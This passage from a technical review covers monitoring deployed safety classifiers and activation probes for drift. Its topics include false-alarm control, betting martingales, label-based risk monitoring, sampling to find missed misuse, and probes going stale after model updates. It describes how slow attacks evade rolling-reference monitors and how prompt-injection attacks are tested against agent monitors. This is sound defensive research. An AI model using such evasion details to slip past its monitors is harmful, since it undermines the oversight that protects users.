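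Dividing the budget in this way is the Bonferroni correction. Leong mentions a slightly less strict alternative, the Šidák correction, which is valid when the charts are independent. It makes little difference with twelve charts and a total error rate of 5%, allowing 0.427% for each chart instead of 0.417%. Charts of the same traffic are rarely independent anyway, because a holiday or an outage can move most of them at once.

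This overlap often makes equal division too strict, because a holiday that sets off six charts gives the team only one event to investigate. The replay can account for this if the operator runs all the charts through the same simulated months. The operator first divides each chart's values by their normal spread to make the charts comparable, then records the highest value on any chart in each month and sets a common threshold from those maxima. The team can also divide the budget unequally, accepting more false alarms from the chart for the product it worries about most and fewer from the others.

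In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days, using an income dataset with 14 features. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200. Singh drew every day's records from the same data, so these alarms came from chance alone. A live service would also have real differences between days.

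The study is less useful on how to combine charts. According to its text, the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for three other tests, including KS. The detailed results don't support this, because they list identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size.

### Gao's audit and the unit of counting

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what it is a rate of. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this for activation monitors on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. Gao uses "alarm" for a decision about a single task, so the rates below are rates of flags, not drift alarms, but the same counting problems apply to both.

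An agent may give its monitor many chances to make a mistake during one task. If each chance has a 5% rate of false flags and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false flag over ten of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a task with twenty checks is 64.2%. If the errors are dependent, the probability for ten checks can be anywhere from 5%, when the errors all happen together, to 50%, when no task has more than one. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks will be interrupted from the per-check rate alone. A drift monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per daily check has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month if the days are independent.

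Gao also tested whether thresholds still work on new tasks. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent reads, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false flag if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent did not do what the attacker wanted. Gao used 100 calibration cases to set thresholds meant to falsely flag at most 10% of cases. On 75 new cases, an activation probe falsely flagged 14 (18.7%), and a monitor that combined the probe with predictions from text falsely flagged 15 (20.0%).

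Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 14 or more false flags would have been about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets involved different user tasks, which was apparently enough to double the intended rate. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of attack, so other monitors may do better or worse.

The equivalent test for a drift monitor is to set the threshold on traffic from January to June, change nothing, and count the alarms from July to September. With a budget of one false alarm a month, the operator expects about three. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time and would clearly suggest that the threshold is too low. Five would not be unusual, so a three-month test can detect a large error in the threshold but not a modest one.

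Strong guarantees require more history than most operators have. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples needed to certify, with 95% confidence, that a threshold's false-flag rate is at most α:

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5%, this comes to 59 examples. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, so the audit set no threshold. If each month of drift monitoring counts as one example, an operator needs 59 independent months, almost five years of traffic, to certify that at most 5% of months will have a false alarm, and resampling the same 26 weeks does not add independent months.

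Days are easier to collect. With 365 independent days and a threshold at the highest value of the year, the same formula gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.8% a day, or about one false alarm every four months. But neighbouring days are rarely independent, and a fast-growing service may have changed a lot over the year.

False flags can also be concentrated in one kind of traffic, which an overall rate doesn't show. At Gao's stricter setting, the text-only monitor falsely flagged 2.7% of all harmless AgentDojo cases, but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging tool Slack. Both percentages come from the same two flagged cases, so they are imprecise, but an operator should still check whether one product or group of users accounts for most of the false alarms.

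### References that move with the traffic

A fixed reference window becomes less representative as the service changes. New products attract new users, and after a year the monitor may raise a daily alarm about growth everyone already knows about. An operator can instead use a rolling reference, such as the average of the previous 28 days. Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments where harmless traffic changes gradually, but the paper includes no test of how well it works.

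A rolling reference can hide a slow attack because it adjusts to the attack too. Suppose an attacker at the hypothetical service adds three more flagged requests every day. With a fixed reference and a threshold of 192 flags above normal, the attack alone reaches the threshold after 64 days. With a rolling reference that averages the previous 28 days, those days are on average 14.5 days old, so the attack only raises the daily count 3 × 14.5, or about 44 flags, above the reference. The gap is the same after a year, when the attacker is sending more than 1,000 flagged requests a day and has doubled the daily total. The only sign is that alarms come a little over twice a month instead of once, which a busy team could easily mistake for noise.

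A gap between the reference and the live data makes the attack harder to hide. If the 28-day reference ends four weeks before the current day, the attack raises the count by about 128 flags above the reference, and alarms come about eight times a month. But the monitor also takes longer to adjust to harmless growth. Another option is to run both a rolling and a fixed reference and divide the alarm budget between them. The rolling reference catches sudden changes, and the fixed one catches slow changes that the rolling one has absorbed. When the fixed reference causes an alarm, someone has to find out whether the growth is harmless before replacing that reference.

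*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a stricter rule that adds new traffic to the reference only after a check on labelled examples. When the monitor raises an alarm, the operator labels some of the recent traffic and uses it to update the probes that detect the classifier's mistakes. The system accepts the update only if, on separate labelled examples, the updated system catches nearly as much unsafe content as before the drift and blocks only slightly more harmless content. The new kind of traffic then joins the reference, at the same share of traffic it had when the alarm went off.

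Under this rule, an attack can't become part of the reference without first causing an alarm and a review. But in the paper's detection experiment, the new traffic grew from nothing to as much as 30% of the stream over 19,000 items, and a patient attacker could go much more slowly. The rule also requires new labels after every alarm, including false ones.

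## Alarms meant only for harmful change: weighted martingales and sampled labels

An operator can avoid some of the alarms that harmless changes in traffic cause in two main ways. One is to work out how a harmless change in the mix of users would alter the data, and raise an alarm only when the data change in some other way. The other is to estimate how often the detector is wrong instead of watching the distribution of its scores. The best-developed version of the first approach uses a test in which evidence accumulates like a gambler's winnings.

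### The rank of a new score

The test converts each live score into a conformal p-value, which is its rank among the reference scores. With n reference scores,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above the new one) / (n + 1)

If the reference holds 99 scores and four of them are higher than the new one, then p = 5/100 = 0.05. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so a p-value of 0.05 or less comes up 5% of the time, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

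Tied scores, which are common among harmless prompts, make this p-value too large. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) breaks ties at random, so that in unchanged traffic the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

On a busy service, p-values of 0.05 arrive all the time. We can combine many p-values by tracking the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets on every request that its p-value will be small. Each request multiplies the bettor's wealth by a payoff that depends on its p-value. The only rule is that the payoff must average 1 when all p-values are equally likely, so the bettor can't expect to make money while nothing has changed. Statisticians call this wealth a test martingale.

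Prinster and colleagues use a cautious payoff, 1.5 − p for a bet on small p-values. Leong uses a bolder one, 0.3 × p^(−0.7), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Here are both payoffs on the same six requests.

| Request | p-value | Cautious payoff | Wealth | Bold payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
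| 3 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.13 | 4.64 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.96 | 1.41 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 4.41 | 7.54 | 22.7 |

The operator can use Ville's inequality, from 1939, to decide when to raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The bold bettor passes 20 at the sixth request. The cautious bettor can gain at most 50% per request, so it needs at least eight requests.

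Suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. The game is fair, so average wealth when the bettor stops cannot exceed 1. If more than one run in 20 reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1.

This limit holds for as long as the monitor runs, however often the operator checks it, so unlike the KS thresholds, it doesn't require a stated stream length.

### Leong's scan martingale

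A bettor who has been losing for a long time is slow to react to an attack. With the bold payoff, the bettor loses money on about 82% of ordinary requests and makes it back in rare large wins. Wealth typically shrinks by about 40% per request, so it is almost gone after 100 ordinary requests. Even if every attack request then had the smallest p-value that a reference of 500 scores allows in Leong's set-up, it would take about 20 in a row to raise wealth to the threshold. CUSUM charts avoid this problem because their statistic cannot fall below zero.

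Leong avoids it with the scan martingale, which starts a new bettor at every request and keeps the latest 50. Because any of the 50 bettors could raise a false alarm by chance, each must reach 50/α, or 1,000 for α = 5%. Leong also doubles the smaller of the upper and lower ranks, so unusually low scores count as evidence too.

With the same settings for all four classifiers, the scan martingale raised false alarms on 0–1% of 200 drift-free streams per classifier. The KS monitor's rates were between 2.0% and 9.5%, even though Leong had calibrated its threshold separately for each classifier. But the scan martingale's test was easier, because Leong built its drift-free streams by redrawing scores from the same 500 that formed its reference, so the streams contained no new harmless prompts. Real harmless traffic multiplied the KS monitor's false alarms and would probably increase the scan martingale's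 too.

The scan martingale also missed many more attacks on the two large classifiers. Leong let attacks grow to a fixed share of traffic over 50 requests and counted how many streams set off each monitor.

| Final mixing rate | Llama Guard, scan | Llama Guard, KS | ShieldGemma, scan | ShieldGemma, KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 73% | 7% | 67% |
| 20% | 13% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

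On DeBERTa, which method detected more streams depended on whether the scores were measured or simulated. With measured scores at a 20% mixing rate, the scan martingale detected 93% of streams and KS detected between 67% and 87%, depending on how Leong set the KS threshold. With simulated scores, the scan martingale detected 80% and KS detected 100%. Leong therefore claims no advantage in detection.

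The bold payoff explains much of this weakness. An attack request can multiply wealth by at most 14.3, because no p-value can fall below 2/501. Ordinary requests usually reduce wealth, so even attacks this extreme must exceed about 16% of traffic for wealth to grow on average. If Leong's constant were 0.9 instead of 0.3, wealth could grow with attacks at just over 1% of traffic. But each attack request would then multiply wealth by at most 1.56, so reaching 1,000 would take at least 16 of them, and each bettor lasts for only 50 requests. As with the allowance in a CUSUM chart, a setting that suits weak attacks takes longer to raise an alarm.

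### Why reusing one reference weakens the guarantee

Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given everything that came before, and a frozen reference can break that condition. Suppose the 500 stored scores happen to be slightly lower than normal. Every ordinary request then gets a p-value that is slightly too small, and the bettor profits from the same error repeatedly. A single bet is still fair when averaged over all the references the operator might have collected, but the operator uses one reference for every bet. Leong did not prove that the guarantee holds with a frozen reference.

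Leong's simulation of a related test, in which the bettor bets on the average score, suggests how much estimation error matters. The target was at most 5% false alarms. On short streams of 500 requests, the false-alarm rate was 0–0.8% when the bettor knew the true average, 1.0–4.5% when the bettor estimated it from 500 scores, and 0.2–2.2% with 2,000 scores. All of these are within the target, but an error in the average keeps benefiting the bettor for as long as the stream lasts, so the rates could be higher on longer streams.

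Another problem with the scan martingale is that its threshold allows for only 50 bettors, enough for 50 requests, while a service with a million requests a day starts a million bettors. If each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, up to 1,000 a day could reach it by chance on average. Neighbouring bettors bet on almost the same scores, so they would tend to reach it together and cause fewer separate alarms. Leong suggests calibrating the threshold by simulation over the whole planned period, but the martingale was meant to avoid that work.

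An operator who expects to run the monitor indefinitely could aim for a long average run length (the average number of observations before a false alarm) instead of a small chance of ever raising a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues do this with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the winnings of many bettors, one starting at each past moment. If the bets are fair, an alarm threshold of c gives an average run length of at least c.

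### Weighting the reference to match new traffic

An ordinary test martingale reacts to any change in the data. Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, compares each new observation with a reference that it has reweighted to resemble current traffic. The weight of a reference request x is the density ratio

w(x) = (how common requests like x are now) / (how common they were in the reference)

and the p-value becomes the weighted share of scores at or above the new one.

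For example, suppose a reference of 99 requests contains 90 ordinary ones and nine security questions, which tend to score higher. A cybersecurity course then raises security questions from a eleventh of traffic to a half. Each security question in the reference now gets a weight of 0.5/(1/11) = 5.5 and each ordinary request a weight of 0.5/(10/11) = 0.55. A student's question arrives whose score is lower than those of four security questions in the reference but higher than everything else. Without weights, p = 5/100 = 0.05. With them,

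p = (4 × 5.5 + 5.5) / (90 × 0.55 + 9 × 5.5 + 5.5) = 27.5 / 104.5 = 0.26

The score is high compared with the old traffic but normal for a security question, so it is no longer much evidence of a change.

WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The main one tracks prediction errors, such as the difference between a patient's predicted and actual medical costs. The other tracks only the inputs. When the input martingale detects a change, the main martingale begins to estimate weights with a small classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones. If only the input martingale reacts, WATCH classifies the change as mild. If both react, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale reacts, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

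Prinster and colleagues tested a mild change on data from a medical spending survey, where the kind of patient shifted after the 500th of 3,000 new records. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. The ordinary martingale raised one anyway, but the weighted martingale did not. They also gradually increased a brightness distortion in photographs. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, while the weighted one stayed below its threshold until the distortion reached its highest level and only 30% of the images were clean.

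They also measured how quickly the martingales detected a harmful change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The comparison method, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, directly tests whether the error rate has risen. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 observations | 115 | 537 |
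| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights barely slowed detection, but they didn't speed it up either. With thresholds set by average run length instead, the advantage over Podkopaev and Ramdas's method was much smaller on medical spending (102 observations against 111) and disappeared on bicycle rentals (156 against 154).

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are correct and that the data satisfy a condition on how new observations may depend on old ones. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the authors found the omission while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5. They say the correction does not affect their experiments.

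### What the weights would do to a misuse monitor

The main difficulty in applying WATCH to a misuse detector is that it requires the true outcome of every observation. Medical costs and bicycle rentals eventually become known, but almost no live request gets a label.

An operator could feed the detector's scores into the weighted martingale without labels, but the weights would then adjust for changes caused by attacks as well as harmless ones. A sudden rise in malware requests also changes the mix of inputs, and if the reference contains some malware requests, the method can give them more weight until the new traffic looks normal. The method treats a change as mild when the reference contains enough similar examples, whether or not the change is harmful. The monitor would react mainly to requests unlike anything in the reference, including harmless ones.

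Estimating the weights from activations is also hard. Leong estimated density ratios for a different purpose, correcting a classifier's uncertainty after an alarm. The classifier returns "safe", "unsafe" or both, and its answer should include the true label 90% of the time. To estimate the ratios, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish reference examples from new ones, using the 768 to 4,096 numbers in each classifier's internal representation.

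For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression perfectly separated the reference examples from the new traffic. All 300 reference examples were therefore rated as nothing like the new traffic and given the minimum weight of 0.1. With equal weights, the correction has essentially no effect. This happened with all three kinds of change that Leong tested. It did not happen with DeBERTa, although adversarial suffixes still reduced 93% of its weights to the minimum.

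With thousands of numbers per example and only a few hundred examples, a regression can separate almost any two groups. In a control test, Leong split harmless examples for Text-Moderation into two random groups. The regression identified the right group for 94% of the examples it had trained on, but was close to chance on other examples. Although the groups differed only by chance, 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum.

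Leong then compressed each representation to the 32 directions in which the data varied most. On public jailbreaks, Llama Guard's answers then included the true label 88.5% of the time, up from 55.5%, and ShieldGemma's did 89.5% of the time, up from 69%. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did. Leong didn't test whether the compression improved coverage on other changes. The reference examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test provides little evidence about adapting to a harmless change in users.

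In a weighted martingale, the same collapse could prevent any alarm. Perfect separation gives every reference request a tiny weight and the new request a huge one, so the weighted p-value mostly compares the new request with itself. When ties are broken at random, the p-value is then close to a random number, however extreme the score.

Using a few coarse categories, such as product, language and prompt length, would avoid the problem, because the operator can calculate each weight from two shares of traffic, as in the student example. The correction would then cover only shifts in traffic between those categories. Nobody appears to have tested this on a misuse detector, and Prinster and colleagues list language models as future work.

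### Tracking errors with true labels

The alternative is to measure what the operator cares about. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the risk, which is the average loss per request. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate.

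Before launch, the operator labels some requests and calculates an upper bound U₀ on the normal risk. After launch, the operator labels a few random requests at each step and calculates a lower bound L_t on the average risk since monitoring began. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. If U₀ is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The traffic may change in any way during this time. An influx of security students would not set off this monitor unless the detector began to make more mistakes.

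Averaging the risk since launch makes the monitor slow to detect late problems. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The average since launch passes the 10% limit only after another 500 steps. Until then, the change does not meet the monitor's criterion for an alarm, even if every error is observed. An operator could restart the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

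### Adding labels made by a model

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of human labels by having a model label many more requests. Let n be the number of requests with human labels and N the number with only model-made labels. The estimated risk at each step is

R = η × (average loss on the N requests, by model labels)
+ (average loss on the n requests, by human labels)
− η × (average loss on the n requests, by model labels)

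The constant η sets how much the estimate relies on the model. If η is 0, only the human labels count.

Suppose η = 1 and the detector is wrong on 3% of 10,000 requests according to the model's labels. On another 200 requests, human labels show eight errors (4%) and the model's labels show five (2.5%). The estimate is 3 + 4 − 2.5 = 4.5%. The last two terms add 1.5 percentage points to correct for the model's labels showing too few errors.

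This estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, if the requests with human labels are a random sample and the operator chooses η from earlier data. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as with human labels alone.

Adding model-made labels sped up detection only modestly in the experiments. At each step Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 model-made ones, and they allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They monitored a small language model answering multiple-choice questions, and from step 200 they mixed in questions it could not answer. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor that used both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

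Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model. In trials without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true labels after launch failed to raise any alarm.

Model-made labels can even delay an alarm. Subtracting one loss from another widens the range of possible estimates from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues show that the model must agree with the true labels closely enough to make up for this. Such agreement would be difficult to achieve on disguised attacks. If the model overlooks the same requests as the detector, its labels add no information about them, and only human labels can reveal the misses.

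### An error estimate without live labels

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) describes a monitor that needs labels only for training and calibration. The authors trained two linear probes on the internal state of an existing safety classifier. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. GPT-5-Nano labeled each exchange according to a written policy.

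Averaging these probabilities gives an estimated error rate for live traffic. If the classifier passes 9,500 requests with an average error probability of 2% and blocks 500 with an average of 10%, the expected number of errors is 190 + 50 = 240, or 2.4% of all requests. To detect drift, the monitor separately counts the passed and blocked requests that have a high estimated chance of error, and raises an alarm when either count stays higher than normal.

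The test used Llama Guard 3 and ten kinds of harm left out of the probes' training. As the attack grew steadily towards 30% of traffic, the probe-based monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack rate of 11.5%. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores also raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median rate of 13.4%. At those rates, about 420 attack items had arrived before the probe-based alarm and about 570 before the KS alarm.

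However, the probes raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic, and the KS monitor raised none. Both were allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 30%, so a KS monitor with a lower threshold might have closed much of the gap. The result does not show, then, that the probes give a better alarm than the scores.

There is stronger evidence that the internal state contains information the scores lack. When used to correct verdicts, probes that read the internal state caught 9 to 49 percentage points more of the unsafe content the classifiers had missed than probes that read only the confidence score. The classifiers had confidently labeled many of these misses "safe", so the scores gave little sign of a problem.

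An operator of an activation probe already has these internal numbers and could train a similar error estimator on them. But the estimated error rate is reliable only while the estimator remains calibrated on live traffic, and a new attack may ruin that calibration. In a further test, each detected attack was added to the reference before the next one started. Two of the later attacks, one involving fraud and the other material harm, caused no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any requests, so nobody could tell whether the detector was still working.

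After an alarm, an operator using *Regime-Conditional Verification* labels at least 300 items to repair the probes. When attacks make up 11.5% of traffic, a random sample of 300 items contains about 35 attacks. If attacks made up 0.1%, the sample would usually contain none.

### Finding misses when misuse is rare

The overall error rate barely reflects how well a detector catches rare misuse. In the earlier example, a million requests contain 100 attempts at misuse and the detector misses 40. If it began to miss all 100, its error rate would rise by only 0.006 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues mention a simple upper bound on the normal risk, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that adds a margin of 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 labels at 95% confidence. Tighter bounds exist, but no bound can reveal misses if the sample contains none.

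A random sample of 2,000 unflagged requests would probably contain none of the misses, and reviewers would need to label about 125,000 to find five. Even if all 2,000 turn out to be harmless, the 95% upper limit on the share of misuse is about 3/2,000, which allows for as many as 1,500 missed attempts.

The reviewers can do better by concentrating on requests that scored just below the detection threshold. In the table, we assume that 30 of the 40 misses scored between 0.5 and 0.9.

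| Score | Unflagged requests | Misses | Random sample | Misses found | Sample by score | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,500 | 30 | 19 labels | 0.06 | 1,500 labels | 4.7 |
| Below 0.5 | 990,000 | 10 | 1,981 labels | 0.02 | 500 labels | 0.005 |

To estimate the total number of misses, the operator must weight each miss found by one over its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. In the upper band, reviewers read 1,500 of 9,500 requests, so each miss they find represents 6.3 misses, and finding five gives an estimate of about 32. The standard error for this band is about 13 misses, compared with about 120 for the random sample. If a new attack tripled the misses in the band to 90, reviewers would find about 14 instead of 5, which would be good reason to investigate.

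Sampling by score does not help with the lower band. Each miss found there counts as 1,980 misses, so the estimate for the band is almost always zero and very occasionally 1,980. Including the band makes the estimate of all misses about as uncertain as with random sampling. Weights this large also make the bounds used in risk monitoring very loose, because those bounds depend on the largest possible loss. It is better to monitor the upper band separately and report the lower one as largely unknown. Dropping the lower band from the sample would make the results look precise, but the estimate would exclude every attack that fools the detector completely.

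A second model can narrow the search in that band if the operator can afford to run it on every request. Suppose it marks eight of the ten misses and 0.1% of the harmless requests. Reviewers would find those eight misses by reading 998 marked requests, whereas labeling 500 requests at random would almost certainly find none. The other two misses would remain among 989,002 unmarked requests. Reviewers should still label some of those at random, since a new attack that both models miss would appear only there, but at this rate they would need about 500,000 labels to find one miss.

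## A model update under unchanged traffic: canary prompts and stale probes

An operator can check whether a detector has changed by sending the same stored prompts through the system again and comparing the new scores with the old ones. This check does not require labelled live requests, which the operator would need to estimate how often the detector is wrong. It matters most after an update to the language model, because a probe is trained on the activations of one version. If the probe is not retrained when the model changes, it can go stale and miss harmful requests of the kind it used to detect.

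### How much ordinary updates damage a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained linear probes on each model's activations, updated the model, and measured the unchanged probes' ROC-AUC again on the same test prompts. The probes targeted harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and "refusal-compliance", which means telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The study made 2,520 before-and-after comparisons across six layers, five probes per layer and twelve kinds of update.

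Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter can be kept separate or merged into the weights afterwards. QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantised model.

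| Update | Comparisons | Median change in ROC-AUC (points) | Probes that lost 5 points or more | Probes that fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.2 to −0.6 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters did almost the same damage, so the cause is the change in the weights, not the way the operator serves them. Quantisation probably does less harm because its designers try to keep the model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change them.

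Fine-tuning mostly moved the information that the probes rely on rather than destroying it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Suppose, for example, that an activation has only two numbers, the probe's weights are (1, 0), and harmful requests sit at (2, 0) while harmless ones sit at (0, 0). If an update rotates the activations by 60 degrees, harmful requests move to (1, 1.7). They are as far from the harmless ones as before, but the probe's raw score for them has halved.

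The 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model, so they aren't 1,680 independent comparisons. Duan describes QLoRA as the most damaging update, but the comparison is uneven because QLoRA was used only to train on safety behaviour, while the LoRA rows average over safety, privacy and general instructions.

Damage also depended on the target. The next table covers all twelve updates, including quantisation.

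| Target | Median ROC-AUC before | Median change (points) | Change in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate (points) | Probes that lost 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 84.8% | −8.9 | −6.7 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 94.6% | −2.4 | −10.0 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 98.3% | −1.4 | −11.7 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 99.3% | −0.5 | −3.3 | 7.9% |

By the measure in the last column, probes for personal information were seven times as fragile as those for refusal-compliance. This may be partly because some of the adapters retrained how the model handles personal information.

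The order changes at the low false-positive rates that a misuse detector needs. Probes for harmful requests, the target closest to misuse, lost 2.4 points of ROC-AUC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 points. These figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of that is one or two prompts. Still, an operator who checks only ROC-AUC after an update could easily miss a serious loss.

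### How far artificial noise represents an update

Duan's losses are far smaller than the fall from 85% to 50% that Sahoo and colleagues produced in a toxicity classifier with artificial noise. They added random numbers to a model's embeddings of online comments (its internal representation of each whole comment) and rescaled the results to length 1.

The noise was probably much larger than their paper suggests. It equates a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree. But the formula for random noise adds an error of that size to each of 896 numbers separately, and the errors combine to a length of

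0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

For an embedding of length 1, that is a turn of about 31 degrees. Another version of the test adds one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every embedding, which does turn it by about one degree. Sahoo and colleagues report that this version also brought the classifier close to chance at its largest setting. That result is hard to reconcile with the formula, because adding the same vector to every embedding shifts all the raw scores by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect their ranking.

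A real update also applies one change to the whole model, so the activations of similar prompts tend to shift together, whereas the random noise pushed each comment in its own direction. This is presumably why Duan could recover the lost performance by retraining. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently from noise, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown. Their 50% figure is better read as the result of noise overwhelming the signal than as a forecast for the next release.

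The result about confidence is more useful to an operator. Under drift, the classifier made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%. A linear classifier gives high confidence whenever its raw score is far from zero, even if the score is on the wrong side, so average confidence is a poor test for staleness.

### Predicting and repairing stale probes

Duan tried to predict which probes would go stale from information available before the update, such as the probe's accuracy, its layer and the kind of update. Duan scored the predictions by the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage. For an update left out of the training data, the best predictive model reached 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a language model left out of the training data, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller difference than the margin Duan had set in advance.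 Such predictions could help an operator with hundreds of probes decide which to test first, but an operator with one misuse probe can simply test it.

Repair worked better. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitted a map A that turns new activations back into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activations:

score = probe(A × new activation)

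If the map is linear, the operator can fold it into the weights of a linear probe, so the repaired probe needs no more compute to run. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The bar was low, since a case counted as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost ROC-AUC or raised ROC-AUC above 70%. But for the two most fragile targets, the recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, the map made the probes much worse, so the recovery did not come from the fitting procedure alone.

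The operator has to save activations from the old model, or keep a copy of it, to fit this map. Four hundred stored prompts would probably be too few, because a map between activations with several thousand numbers each has millions of entries. But the prompts need no labels, so any harmless traffic will do.

### Anchor-relative probes

Another approach is to build the probe so that updates affect it less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each request by its distances to a fixed list of example prompts, called anchors. The distance between a request's activation u and an anchor's activation v is the angle between them:

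angle = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

With 300 anchors, each request becomes a list of 300 angles, which the probe takes as input instead of the activation. In the "global" version, u and v each concatenate the activations from many layers.

To test updates, they trained probes on XSTest, the collection of unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes that Duan also used for refusal-compliance. They then quantised two Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the change in ROC-AUC, in points, and the fine-tuning rows give the range over four LoRA and QLoRA updates.

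| Model | Update | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 4-bit quantisation | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 4-bit quantisation | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

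The six-layer anchored probes lost much less than the standard ones. But some of that advantage may come from combining six layers rather than from the anchors, because on the larger model the one-layer anchored probes did worse than the standard probes. The staleness test did not include a six-layer standard probe, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the anchors.

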